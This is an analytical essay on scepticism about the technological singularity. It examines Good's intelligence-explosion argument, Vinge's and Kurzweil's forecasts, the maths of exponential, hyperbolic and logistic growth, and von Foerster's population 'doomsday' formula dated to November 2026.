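# Scepticism About the Singularity: Can a Transformation of Human Life by Technology Be Defined or Dated?

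## What the singularity forecast says and where it came from

The singularity forecast is the prediction that within a few decades technology will change human life in kind and not only in degree, most likely because machines will exceed human intelligence and then improve themselves. Its proponents call the moment or period of change "the singularity".

The prediction is that human life will change in kind, as water does when it turns to steam, that technology will drive the change rather than, say, war or a shift in the climate, and that it will come soon, within a stated number of decades. A person can accept some of these claims without the others. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defended the argument that machines will one day far exceed human intelligence, but he allowed centuries for the first human-level machine and wrote that he would be surprised to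 see one within thirty years. Someone else might think very capable machines are close and still doubt that they will change ordinary life much.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having an ordinary finite value, often because it becomes infinite. The first known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memorial article by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled talking with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on early electronic computers, about the accelerating progress of technology and how it changed people's lives. That progress, Ulam wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

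This is one sentence in a long article, and later writers have based a good deal on it. Ulam paraphrases von Neumann rather than quoting him. He does not date the conversation, mention intelligent machines or give a deadline. The 1958 article therefore contains the claims about kind and cause but not the claim about timing. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were "amazingly correct", but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards did not come.

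Intelligent machines came into the idea with the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, remarked that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, with all the problems of science and technology passing to machines. Six years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the remark into an argument. In order, it runs:

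1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

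The first three steps are hard to fault, since they follow largely from the definition. The bigger inference is from the third step to the fourth, and Chalmers argued for it as follows. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine can design something better than anything people could have designed, and so something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and to the one after that. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a series of ever more intelligent machines. Chalmers allowed for what he called defeaters, since a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban could each stop the series. He also granted that the argument assumes intelligence is a single thing that can be measured and compared across very different systems, and that a critic might deny this.

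Good's argument has a further gap that matters more for the forecast. Each machine can improve on the last without the total improvement ever becoming large. If the first machine improves on its designers by 10 per cent, the second on the first by 5 per cent, the third on the second by 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Good's conclusion therefore also requires that the gains do not shrink too fast. Whether they would depends on how hard research becomes as it advances, which no definition can settle.

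Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build his machine within the twentieth century, which then had 35 years left. He expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. All three claims had now been made, though the forecast did not yet have its name.

The singularity forecast came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first printed attempt at the subject. The version that spread was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. It opened with the prediction: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman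 intelligence." It added that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain itself. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the remarkably steady curve of hardware improvement over the previous decades. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, he gave a specific window: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The window applies to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge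 expected the upheaval to come soon afterward, perhaps within months or even days.

Vinge used an analogy from evolution to explain why the singularity would be a change in kind and not just very fast ordinary progress. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, through trials in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental trials at far higher speeds would, he thought, be as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Von Neumann seemed to him to be talking about normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would get only a "glut of technical riches". The analogy illustrates what a change in kind would be like, but it gives no reason to think that one is near, and for that the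 essay relies on the hardware curve.

Vinge was also an early sceptic of his own forecast. "Well, maybe it won't happen at all", he wrote. Participants at a 1992 workshop had disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the raw power of a brain. A minority put the gap at a factor of a thousand, and most expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If the gap was that large, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers could not automate such complex work, and nothing would ever wake up. He returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" But he did not think that people could choose this outcome. He argued that if the singularity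 can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which bans it only hands it to someone else.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to many more readers with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He predicted from long records of exponential improvement in computing that the singularity would arrive in 2045.

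### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Vinge and Kurzweil both argued from curves, and the word "singularity" comes from the study of curves, so it helps to know which curves have one. Below, A is the quantity that grows (computing speed, say), t is time in years, and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows at time t. The worked examples of the three curves all start at A = 1.

A quantity A grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its current size: dA/dt = kA, where k is a constant. Its doubling time is then constant. If A starts at 1 and doubles every two years, the formula is A = 2^(t/2), which gives 2 after two years, 4 after four and 1,024 after twenty. Exponential growth can be slow. A bank account that earns 1 per cent a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double, as the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out in *Why the Singularity is Not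 a Singularity*, a post for CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

Growth is hyperbolic when the rate rises faster than in proportion to the size, as in dA/dt = kA^r with r greater than 1. If r = 2, k = 1/4 and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 4/(4 − t), with t in years. A reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and at t = 4 the formula divides by zero.

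These numbers come from a thought experiment that Chalmers took from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that it takes two years of design work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The feedback does not have to be this strong. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, a review of the mathematical models, Anders Sandberg (2009) found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

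Logistic growth, the S-curve, begins like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling K: dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K). While A is much smaller than K, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and has little effect. As A nears K, the factor shrinks towards zero, and so does growth. With a ceiling of 100 and the same early pace as the exponential example, A is 3.9 after four years and 91 after twenty.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 100) |
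|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 40 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1,024 | no meaning | 91 |

Of these three formulas, only the hyperbolic one reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential takes two years for every doubling, so it would need forever to double infinitely many times, and the logistic never passes its ceiling. Growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity at a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) worked through a class of curves that lie between the exponential and the hyperbolic. One example is dA/dt = A log(A), starting at A = 2 because log(1) is zero and a quantity that started at 1 would never change. A eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite on every date.

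Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Felten knew of no theoretical basis for it, and Ord, who takes the models seriously, is not sure that anyone working on them believes it. He defends the more modest claim that a hyperbola might describe the growth of AI well for a while, perhaps across an enormous range of capability, before some limit takes over. That is a reasonable way to use a model, but it changes what a date means. The date is the year in which the hyperbola would reach infinity, even if reality departs from the curve before then. An exponential has no such year, so the forecaster has to choose a level and explain why life should change there. The table also shows that the curves can be hard to tell apart early on. After four years the exponential and the logistic differ by about 3 per cent, which noise in real measurements could easily hide, but by year twenty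 the exponential is eleven times the logistic.

### Two kinds of public doubt

Public scepticism about the singularity can mean doubt that named computer scientists, economists, philosophers and commentators argue for in public. Felten, for example, described himself as a "Singularity skeptic", like many in his field. The term can also mean doubt among the general public, as measured by surveys that ask people what they expect from AI and by when. A critic's doubt can be judged by the reasons given for it. Survey respondents usually give no reasons and may never have encountered Good's argument, so their answers are evidence about what people expect but very weak evidence about what machines will do.

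The named critics object on different grounds. Some complain that nobody has settled what would count as a singularity. Even AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, acknowledges that people have used the term inconsistently, and in July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared that the world was already in one. Some object to the dates because, they say, a smooth curve cannot supply one. Others expect growth to slow, since growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. A related worry is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, so AI that improves AI would gain less with each round. Many economists see the obstacle as the slow spread of any new technology through firms, hospitals and governments. Critics also cite the record of past forecasts, beginning with Good's, since the machine he predicted had not been built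 by the end of the twentieth century.

Two older objections are more fundamental but probably matter less here. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that no computation can reproduce human thought, and the philosopher John Searle argued that even a perfect imitation of a brain might have no mind. Chalmers replied that the forecast does not depend on either point. It does not require the machine to be an ordinary computer, and if intelligence means what a system can do, a machine with superhuman output would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

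## Kurzweil's date of 2045 and whether a curve can supply a date

Ray Kurzweil set the threshold for a transformation of human life at the point where one year's production of computers would add a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and he predicted that this would happen in 2045. He used a theory to explain why computing should keep getting cheaper at an accelerating pace, and a short calculation to turn that trend into a date.

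### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, set out the theory roughly like this:

1. An evolutionary process, whether biological or technological, uses the methods it has already produced to produce the next ones. Engineers design new chips on computers built from the old ones.
2. Better tools shorten the wait for the next better tool, so progress speeds up.
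3. As a technology becomes better value, people put more money into it, and the growth rate itself rises.
4. Each particular method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve and eventually runs out.
5. A new paradigm then takes over, and the overall growth continues.

Kurzweil uses the last two steps to answer the objection that no exponential growth lasts. He agrees that this is true of any single method. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But by his count chips were the fifth paradigm of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, probably made from carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon about a nanometre wide.

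His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines of the 1890 US census. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. Each step up the chart's logarithmic scale multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil's line curves upwards because the time speed per dollar took to double fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote. The formula he fitted to the century's data is S = 10^(6 × 3.4^x − 11), where S is calculations per second for $1,000 and x is the number of centuries since 1900.

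*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, derives a curve of this shape. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and lets N grow exponentially too. The equation becomes dW/dt = c₁c₂N × W, so the growth rate, c₁c₂N, rises with N. The result is a "double exponential", which outgrows every ordinary exponential. Because it still stays finite on every date, much like the in-between curves that Toby Ord studied, Kurzweil's equations contain no singular year.

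The model depends heavily on c₂ being constant, which assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much people already know. Kurzweil thought the model was too cautious, since innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But if each discovery makes the next one harder, c₂ falls over time and can cancel out the growth in N.

Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, explained why the trend should be predictable when inventions are not by comparing it to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. The comparison explains how messy events can produce a smooth trend. It gives less reason to expect the trend to last, because the laws that govern a gas are known and do not change, whereas the "law" here is a summary of past data. Randy Isaac of IBM explained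 Moore's law more modestly, as a set of industry expectations and goals, a view Kurzweil quotes in order to reject. Companies that plan for a doubling and invest to meet it can keep a trend very regular until it becomes too expensive.

### How the calculation reaches 2045

The calculation is in the third chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, and it begins with the brain. Kurzweil used three estimates, each of which scales up from a part of the brain that researchers had managed to imitate:

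- The roboticist Hans Moravec worked from the retina, which detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. At some 100 computer instructions per detection, that is a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the relevant part of the retina, which gives roughly 10^14 (a hundred trillion) a second for the whole.
- Lloyd Watts, who modelled hearing, needed about 10^11 calculations per second to locate sounds as well as people do. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which again suggests about 10^14.
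- A simulation of 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum at the University of Texas took 10^8 calculations per second. Scaled up to 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^15.

Kurzweil chose 10^16 calculations per second as a cautious estimate for one human brain. Simulating every connection in detail might need 10^19, but he thought that was necessary only for copying a particular person. He rounded the human population to ten billion, or 10^10, so all human brains together come to 10^26 calculations per second.

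Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. The world was spending about $100 billion a year on computing, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. That is a billion times $1,000, so a year's new computers would supply 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations per second, the same as all human brains. He did not call this the singularity, because it would not yet be a profound expansion of intelligence. By the mid-2040s, he projected, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, and $1 trillion would buy 10^35, a billion times the human total. He set the date at 2045 "for that reason".

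Kurzweil's multiplication is correct, but AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, found other gaps when it reconstructed his argument in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He compares the computers built in one year with all the brains in existence, when the fair comparison would be with all the computers in use. That matters little if computers last only a few years. The bigger problem is his threshold of a billion times the raw power of all humanity. AI Impacts could see why this might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive ought to have happened, but not why the singularity should happen there. If machines with as much raw power as all of humanity would not transform life in the early 2030s, the calculation does not explain why it would take a billion times as much. Kurzweil's question-and-answer piece adds to the problem by describing the singularity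 as the point where machines redesign themselves so fast that unenhanced people cannot follow, which might happen well before or well after machines reach the threshold.

The calculation includes no figure for software. Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough and allowed about ten extra years for software, during which neuroscientists would work out how the brain works. He argued that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of brain data were doubling every year. AI Impacts objected that he never converted these trends into a date for finished software, so a reader cannot tell whether it would be ready on time.

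### What the date is most sensitive to

Kurzweil wrote that the date hardly depends on his estimate of the brain's computing capacity. If that capacity were a thousand times greater than he thought, the singularity would come only about eight years later. A millionfold underestimate would delay it by about fifteen years, and a billionfold underestimate by about twenty-one.

This depends on the growth rate, though it looks very robust. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which fit into eight years only if each takes less than ten months. The 2045 date requires even faster growth, because the computing that $1,000 buys has to rise from 10^17 to 10^26 between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s. That is thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one about every five months. Kurzweil reported a doubling time of about a year in 2005, so most of the case for 2045, rather than some later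 decade, depends on the expectation that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

The table shows what happens if it does not. Each fixed-rate projection starts from 10^9 calculations per second for $1,000, roughly what Kurzweil gave for a personal computer in 2005. Sixteen months is the doubling time he reported in 2024. Thirty months is about what Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) found for 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, a study for the research group Epoch AI.

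| Doubling time after 2005 | Year when $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second | Delay if the brain estimate is 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, as Kurzweil expected | mid-2040s | 8 years |
| 12 months | 2061 | 10 years |
| 16 months | 2080 | 13 years |
| 30 months | 2146 | 25 years |

Nothing else in the calculation moves the date this much, though the threshold has the second-largest effect. If doublings are yearly, a threshold of a billion times all human brains puts the date thirty years later than a threshold equal to all human brains, and Kurzweil chose between them by judgement. At the same rate, keeping spending at $100 billion a year instead of letting it rise to $1 trillion would delay the date by a little over three years.

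The book is not fully consistent on the growth rate either. Under the fitted formula in its appendix, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second around 2049, several years later than in the chapter that sets the date. The appendix also puts world spending on computing already at about $1 trillion a year, ten times the chapter's figure. A difference of a few years hardly matters in a forecast of this kind, but it shows that "2045" is less exact than it looks.

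### The dates he kept and the pace of computing since

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil still predicted the singularity for 2045 and a machine that passes a strict Turing test for 2029. To pass, the machine must converse in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person. "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity", he wrote. The Romanian news agency Mediafax has since reported both dates unchanged.

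Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 but changed his description of what will happen then. In 2005 he predicted that new machines would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. In 2024 he described people connecting their brains to computers in the cloud and multiplying their own intelligence "many millions-fold". He also stressed that "singularity" is a metaphor for a change too radical to understand with present intelligence, and that he does not expect any rate to become infinite. His earlier calculation dated only the event he described in 2005, so he needs a separate argument for expecting the new one in the same year.

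The sequel also lets us test the curve. Kurzweil reports that a dollar in 2023 bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book came out. His 2001 formula implies an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period, so the real gain was about a twentieth of the forecast. Under the formula, the doubling time should have fallen from fourteen months to eleven over those years, but he now puts it at about sixteen. In 2001 he emphasised that the line on his logarithmic chart bent upwards, whereas he calls the line on his 2024 chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, roughly straight. The New Republic's *The Prophet* gives the sequel's figure for the total gain as 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, or a doubling about every eighteen months, so the pace since 2005 is close to the long-run average. Eighty years of steady exponential growth is remarkable and supports the claim that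 computing can keep improving as one method after another reaches its end, but the extra acceleration needed for the 2045 date has not appeared.

Other measures show slower progress, partly because Kurzweil plots the best machine available, not the typical one. At Nvidia's list prices, $1,000 spent on the company's top consumer graphics card bought about 52 trillion calculations per second at the standard 32-bit precision in October 2022, and about the same with the successor card in January 2025. The newer card improved mostly on AI work, which can use much less precise arithmetic. Even by Nvidia's highest count, using four-bit numbers, $1,000 bought under 2 × 10^15 calculations per second in 2025, whereas Kurzweil had expected 10^16 by around 2020. If his sixteen-month doubling time has held into 2026, a dollar now buys about 55,000 times as much computing as it did in 2005, while the formula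 gives about 2.3 million times as much.

Moore's law has continued past the 2019 deadline, though in a weaker form. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of what it calls 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, but that name no longer corresponds to the size of any part of the transistor, and each generation costs far more to develop than the last. Nanotubes did not replace silicon. The trend continued with silicon chips that have thousands of simple processors working in parallel, which engineers first developed for video game graphics. One can count these chips as the new paradigm that the law predicted, or as a way to get more out of the old one. The theory has no rule for deciding between these readings, so its fifth step is hard to refute.

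AI meanwhile advanced quickly, even though computing became cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil had predicted. Developers were willing to spend many millions on one system, so they did not wait until $1,000 could buy as much computing power as a human brain. This progress favours Kurzweil's expectation of capable machines by the end of the 2020s, but it casts doubt on how he reached it, because the price of a brain-sized computer turned out to be a poor guide to when such machines would arrive.

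### Milestones that crowd towards the present

Kurzweil's evidence for acceleration extends beyond computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots major events in evolution and history, from the origin of life through the first mammals, spoken language, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web appeared only fourteen years after the personal computer. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as one continuous acceleration that began in biology and continues in technology.

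Critics, including the biologist PZ Myers, usually object that Kurzweil chose the events. People remember the recent past in detail and the distant past in outline. A list with separate entries for the telephone, radio, the computer and the personal computer, but only a few for hundreds of millions of years of animal life, will show milestones speeding up.

This kind of selection can produce the straight line by itself. Suppose someone picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. The gap between each event and the next is always 90 per cent of the time since the earlier one, so the points make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes, whatever happened in history. The milestones also seem to pile up at the present because the chart measures time back from the present. The writer Kevin Kelly (2006) pointed out in *The Singularity Is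 Always Near* that whenever somebody draws such a chart, it shows the great change arriving at about that time.

Kurzweil had already responded in his book to the charge that he had chosen which events to plot. He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The compilers disagreed over events and dates, which made the line thicker, but the trend was the same. He also cited the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had grouped the events from thirteen such lists into 28 clusters, or "canonical milestones", and found the same progression.

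That is a fair reply to the accusation that he arranged the points to suit himself. It does not deal with a bias that all the compilers share. They all looked back from about the same date and knew far more about the last few centuries than about the Cambrian period, and combining fifteen lists averages out their individual quirks but leaves a common habit in place. (The lists are not wholly independent of one another, either. Two of the fifteen are Modis's.)

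Some acceleration is surely real. For most of the history of life there were only single cells, and better records would not reveal a billion-year-old equivalent of the Industrial Revolution. But the chart cannot date anything in the next few decades. Moving the point of convergence from 2000 to 2050 does not visibly shift an event a billion years old. Only the last few milestones bear on the date, and the choice of events matters most for those.

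### Modis's ceiling, and why early data cannot show one

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, used much the same data and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He treated the milestones as equally important and used the spacing between them to measure jumps in complexity, with a shorter gap meaning a bigger jump. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve and preferred the logistic, on "the quality of the fits and common sense". The logistic curve implied that the growth of complexity had already reached its maximum rate and would start to slow.

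The two curves are hard to choose between for a mathematical reason that applies to any growing quantity. Let E be an exponential, and let A be the logistic curve that matches it at the start but has a ceiling K. Then A = E/(1 + E/K), which rearranges to A/E = 1 − A/K. The fraction by which the logistic falls short of the exponential therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. It is 1 per cent below the exponential when it reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, and 10 per cent below when it reaches 10 per cent.

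A ceiling is therefore almost impossible to detect until growth is close to it. With measurements accurate to within 10 per cent, the bend first becomes noticeable at a tenth of the ceiling, only about three doubling times before the halfway point, where absolute growth is fastest. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the halfway point is fewer than seven doubling times away, or less than nine years if the doubling time is sixteen months. The computers on Kurzweil's charts differ from the trend by much more than 10 per cent, so a straight line through them is as compatible with a ceiling a hundred times today's level as with no ceiling at all. Sceptics therefore cannot infer a limit from the early data, and Kurzweil cannot rule one out. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise says that Modis's milestones could be the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence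 that ends in a singularity.

The same algebra shows that an exponential has no "knee", the stage at which Kurzweil says growth turns explosive. In 2005 he thought the world was just reaching it, and in 2024 he wrote that it had entered "the sharply steepening part". Where the curve appears to steepen depends on the chart's scale, so the knee can't be used to locate the present on the curve. On an ordinary linear scale, a plot of ten doublings seems to take off around the eighth, while a plot of twenty looks flat for the first ten and seems to take off around the eighteenth.

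A curve can't show where growth will stop without a reason from outside it, and Kurzweil looked for one in physics. He accepted that rabbits in Australia multiply only until they run out of food, but argued that computing still has much room to grow. Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that a one-kilogram computer could in theory perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, and Kurzweil thought 10^42 possible without serious heat. Both are far above the 10^26 that he needs for 2045. Physics therefore does not rule out the forecast, but a technology can stop growing long before it reaches a physical limit, for instance when the next factory would cost more than its sales could recover.

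Modis's reason was that society regulates runaway trends, sometimes without anyone intending it, as it did with deadly car accidents and rampant population growth. This is plausible in those cases, but they are a loose analogy for technology in general, and the argument does not establish when the slowing should start.

About twenty years after making his forecasts, Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that the exponential fit had predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he could see none. The logistic fit predicted the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. But Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, already counts AI as a milestone comparable with the Internet, and expects the next one of that size around 2050 to 2052. By his reckoning, then,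 the milestone arrived at least eight years before the logistic date but later than the exponential fit predicted. Neither curve predicted well, and that assessment depends on Modis's judgement of what counts as a milestone.

Modis has held to the general view. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) argues that the milestones from fire to AI follow the bell-shaped rate of growth of a logistic curve, and that novelty may soon come more slowly. He sees a parallel in world population, whose growth rate has already peaked. His work shows that a competent forecaster can fit the same history with a curve that has no explosion. It is weak evidence that the slowdown has begun, because the selection problem in Kurzweil's chart is just as serious here.

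### Allen's complexity brake and the rising cost of ideas

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect a slowdown that does not depend on any curve. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), an article for *MIT Technology Review*, they argued that faster hardware would not bring the singularity without software to match, and that such software required a scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that understanding. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain seemed to them an extreme case, since evolution has fitted its circuits to many particular purposes. Understanding might still come in a sudden breakthrough, but nobody can predict the date of one by extending a curve. Allen and Greaves did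 not call the singularity impossible, but they thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a week or so later, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He defended progress in software by citing a report to the US president about a standard planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed, because it has to fit in the genome. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes once repetition is removed, with perhaps half of it concerned with the brain. That is smaller than many commercial programs. He thought the brain's vast detail comes from repeating a limited number of patterns and from learning.

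The software example is impressive, but it is a single problem that mathematicians already understood well. The genome argument shows that the instructions for growing a brain are short, but short instructions can produce very intricate things, so the brain may still be hard to understand.

AI did not come about in the way either side expected. Engineers trained large artificial neural networks on enormous quantities of text and other data, without decoding the brain, which Kurzweil had expected them to do by the mid-2020s. They still only partly understand how the resulting systems work. By 2024 such systems were passing bar exams and writing computer code, and they have improved considerably since. This counts against Allen more than Kurzweil, because the argument for a long delay assumed that understanding had to come first, and people can build things they do not understand. Allen was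 right that hardware curves alone could not date the breakthrough, but it came decades sooner than he and Greaves seem to have expected.

Measurements support the broader idea that progress gets harder as it goes on. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and a colleague defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it, and tracked it over decades in several fields. In their most striking case, computer chips, transistor counts kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but maintaining that rate came to require more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year in chips and halved roughly every thirteen years in the US economy as a whole.

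Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the growth rate is c₁c₂N, so eighteen times the resources should bring roughly eighteen times the growth rate. The chip industry's growth rate stayed about the same. The comparison is loose, because Kurzweil's N is spending on computing, not a count of researchers. On these figures, his c₂, the knowledge that a given effort adds, shrank almost as fast as the effort grew, and the second layer of exponential growth disappeared.

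Progress can continue while research productivity falls, as long as research effort grows enough to compensate. Chips kept improving for half a century because companies kept hiring, and AI systems that do research could enlarge the workforce much faster than universities can. If productivity goes on falling at 7 per cent a year, research effort on chips has to double about every ten years to keep the doubling time where it is. To cut the doubling time from sixteen months to the five that Kurzweil's calculation needs for its last stretch, effort would have to roughly triple on top of that.

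## The growth of population and output, and a date that has passed

Records of human population go back much further than records of computing prices, and for most of that time population grew faster than exponentially. Economists have a simple explanation for this acceleration, and it implies that population follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois used past populations to estimate that date as Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

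### How more people can mean faster growth

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived the hyperbola from two assumptions. The first, which he took from Thomas Malthus, is that technology limits population. When people learn to produce more food, their numbers rise until income per person is back at subsistence. The second is that people produce technology. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology advances twice as fast in a population twice as large.

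Let p be population and A the level of technology. With a fixed amount of land, output is Y = A p^α, where α lies between 0 and 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A p^(α−1). The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Population settles where income per person equals the subsistence level, s. This gives p^(1−α) = A/s, so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.
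2. Technology grows in proportion to the number of potential inventors: (dA/dt)/A = gp, where g is the inventiveness of the average person.
3. Together these give (dp/dt)/p = cp, where c = g/(1−α).
4. Multiplying both sides by p gives dp/dt = cp². The solution is p = 1/(c(T − t)), which is infinite when t = T.

A population twice as large thus grows at twice the percentage rate and gains four times as many people a year.

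The outcome can be the same even if ideas become harder to find. Kremer also considered the case in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a smaller percentage as technology improves. The population growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population. The curve is less steep, but it still reaches infinity at a finite date.

### Von Foerster's formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had arrived at almost the same curve without the economics. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-American physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and his co-authors were two of his students. They began with the S-curve that biologists use for fruit flies in a milk bottle, which multiply until crowding stops them. People, they argued, can communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population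 may be better at keeping itself alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is nearly Kremer's solution. The formula differed from the estimates by about 7 per cent on average, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 in the date corresponds to mid-November. Von Foerster chose the 13th partly because it was his birthday, according to the Hindustan Times article *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026).

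The three researchers thought the date was fairly secure. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards and found a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. They reported this as a bit of fun, but it also showed the risk of using the formula outside the period of the data.

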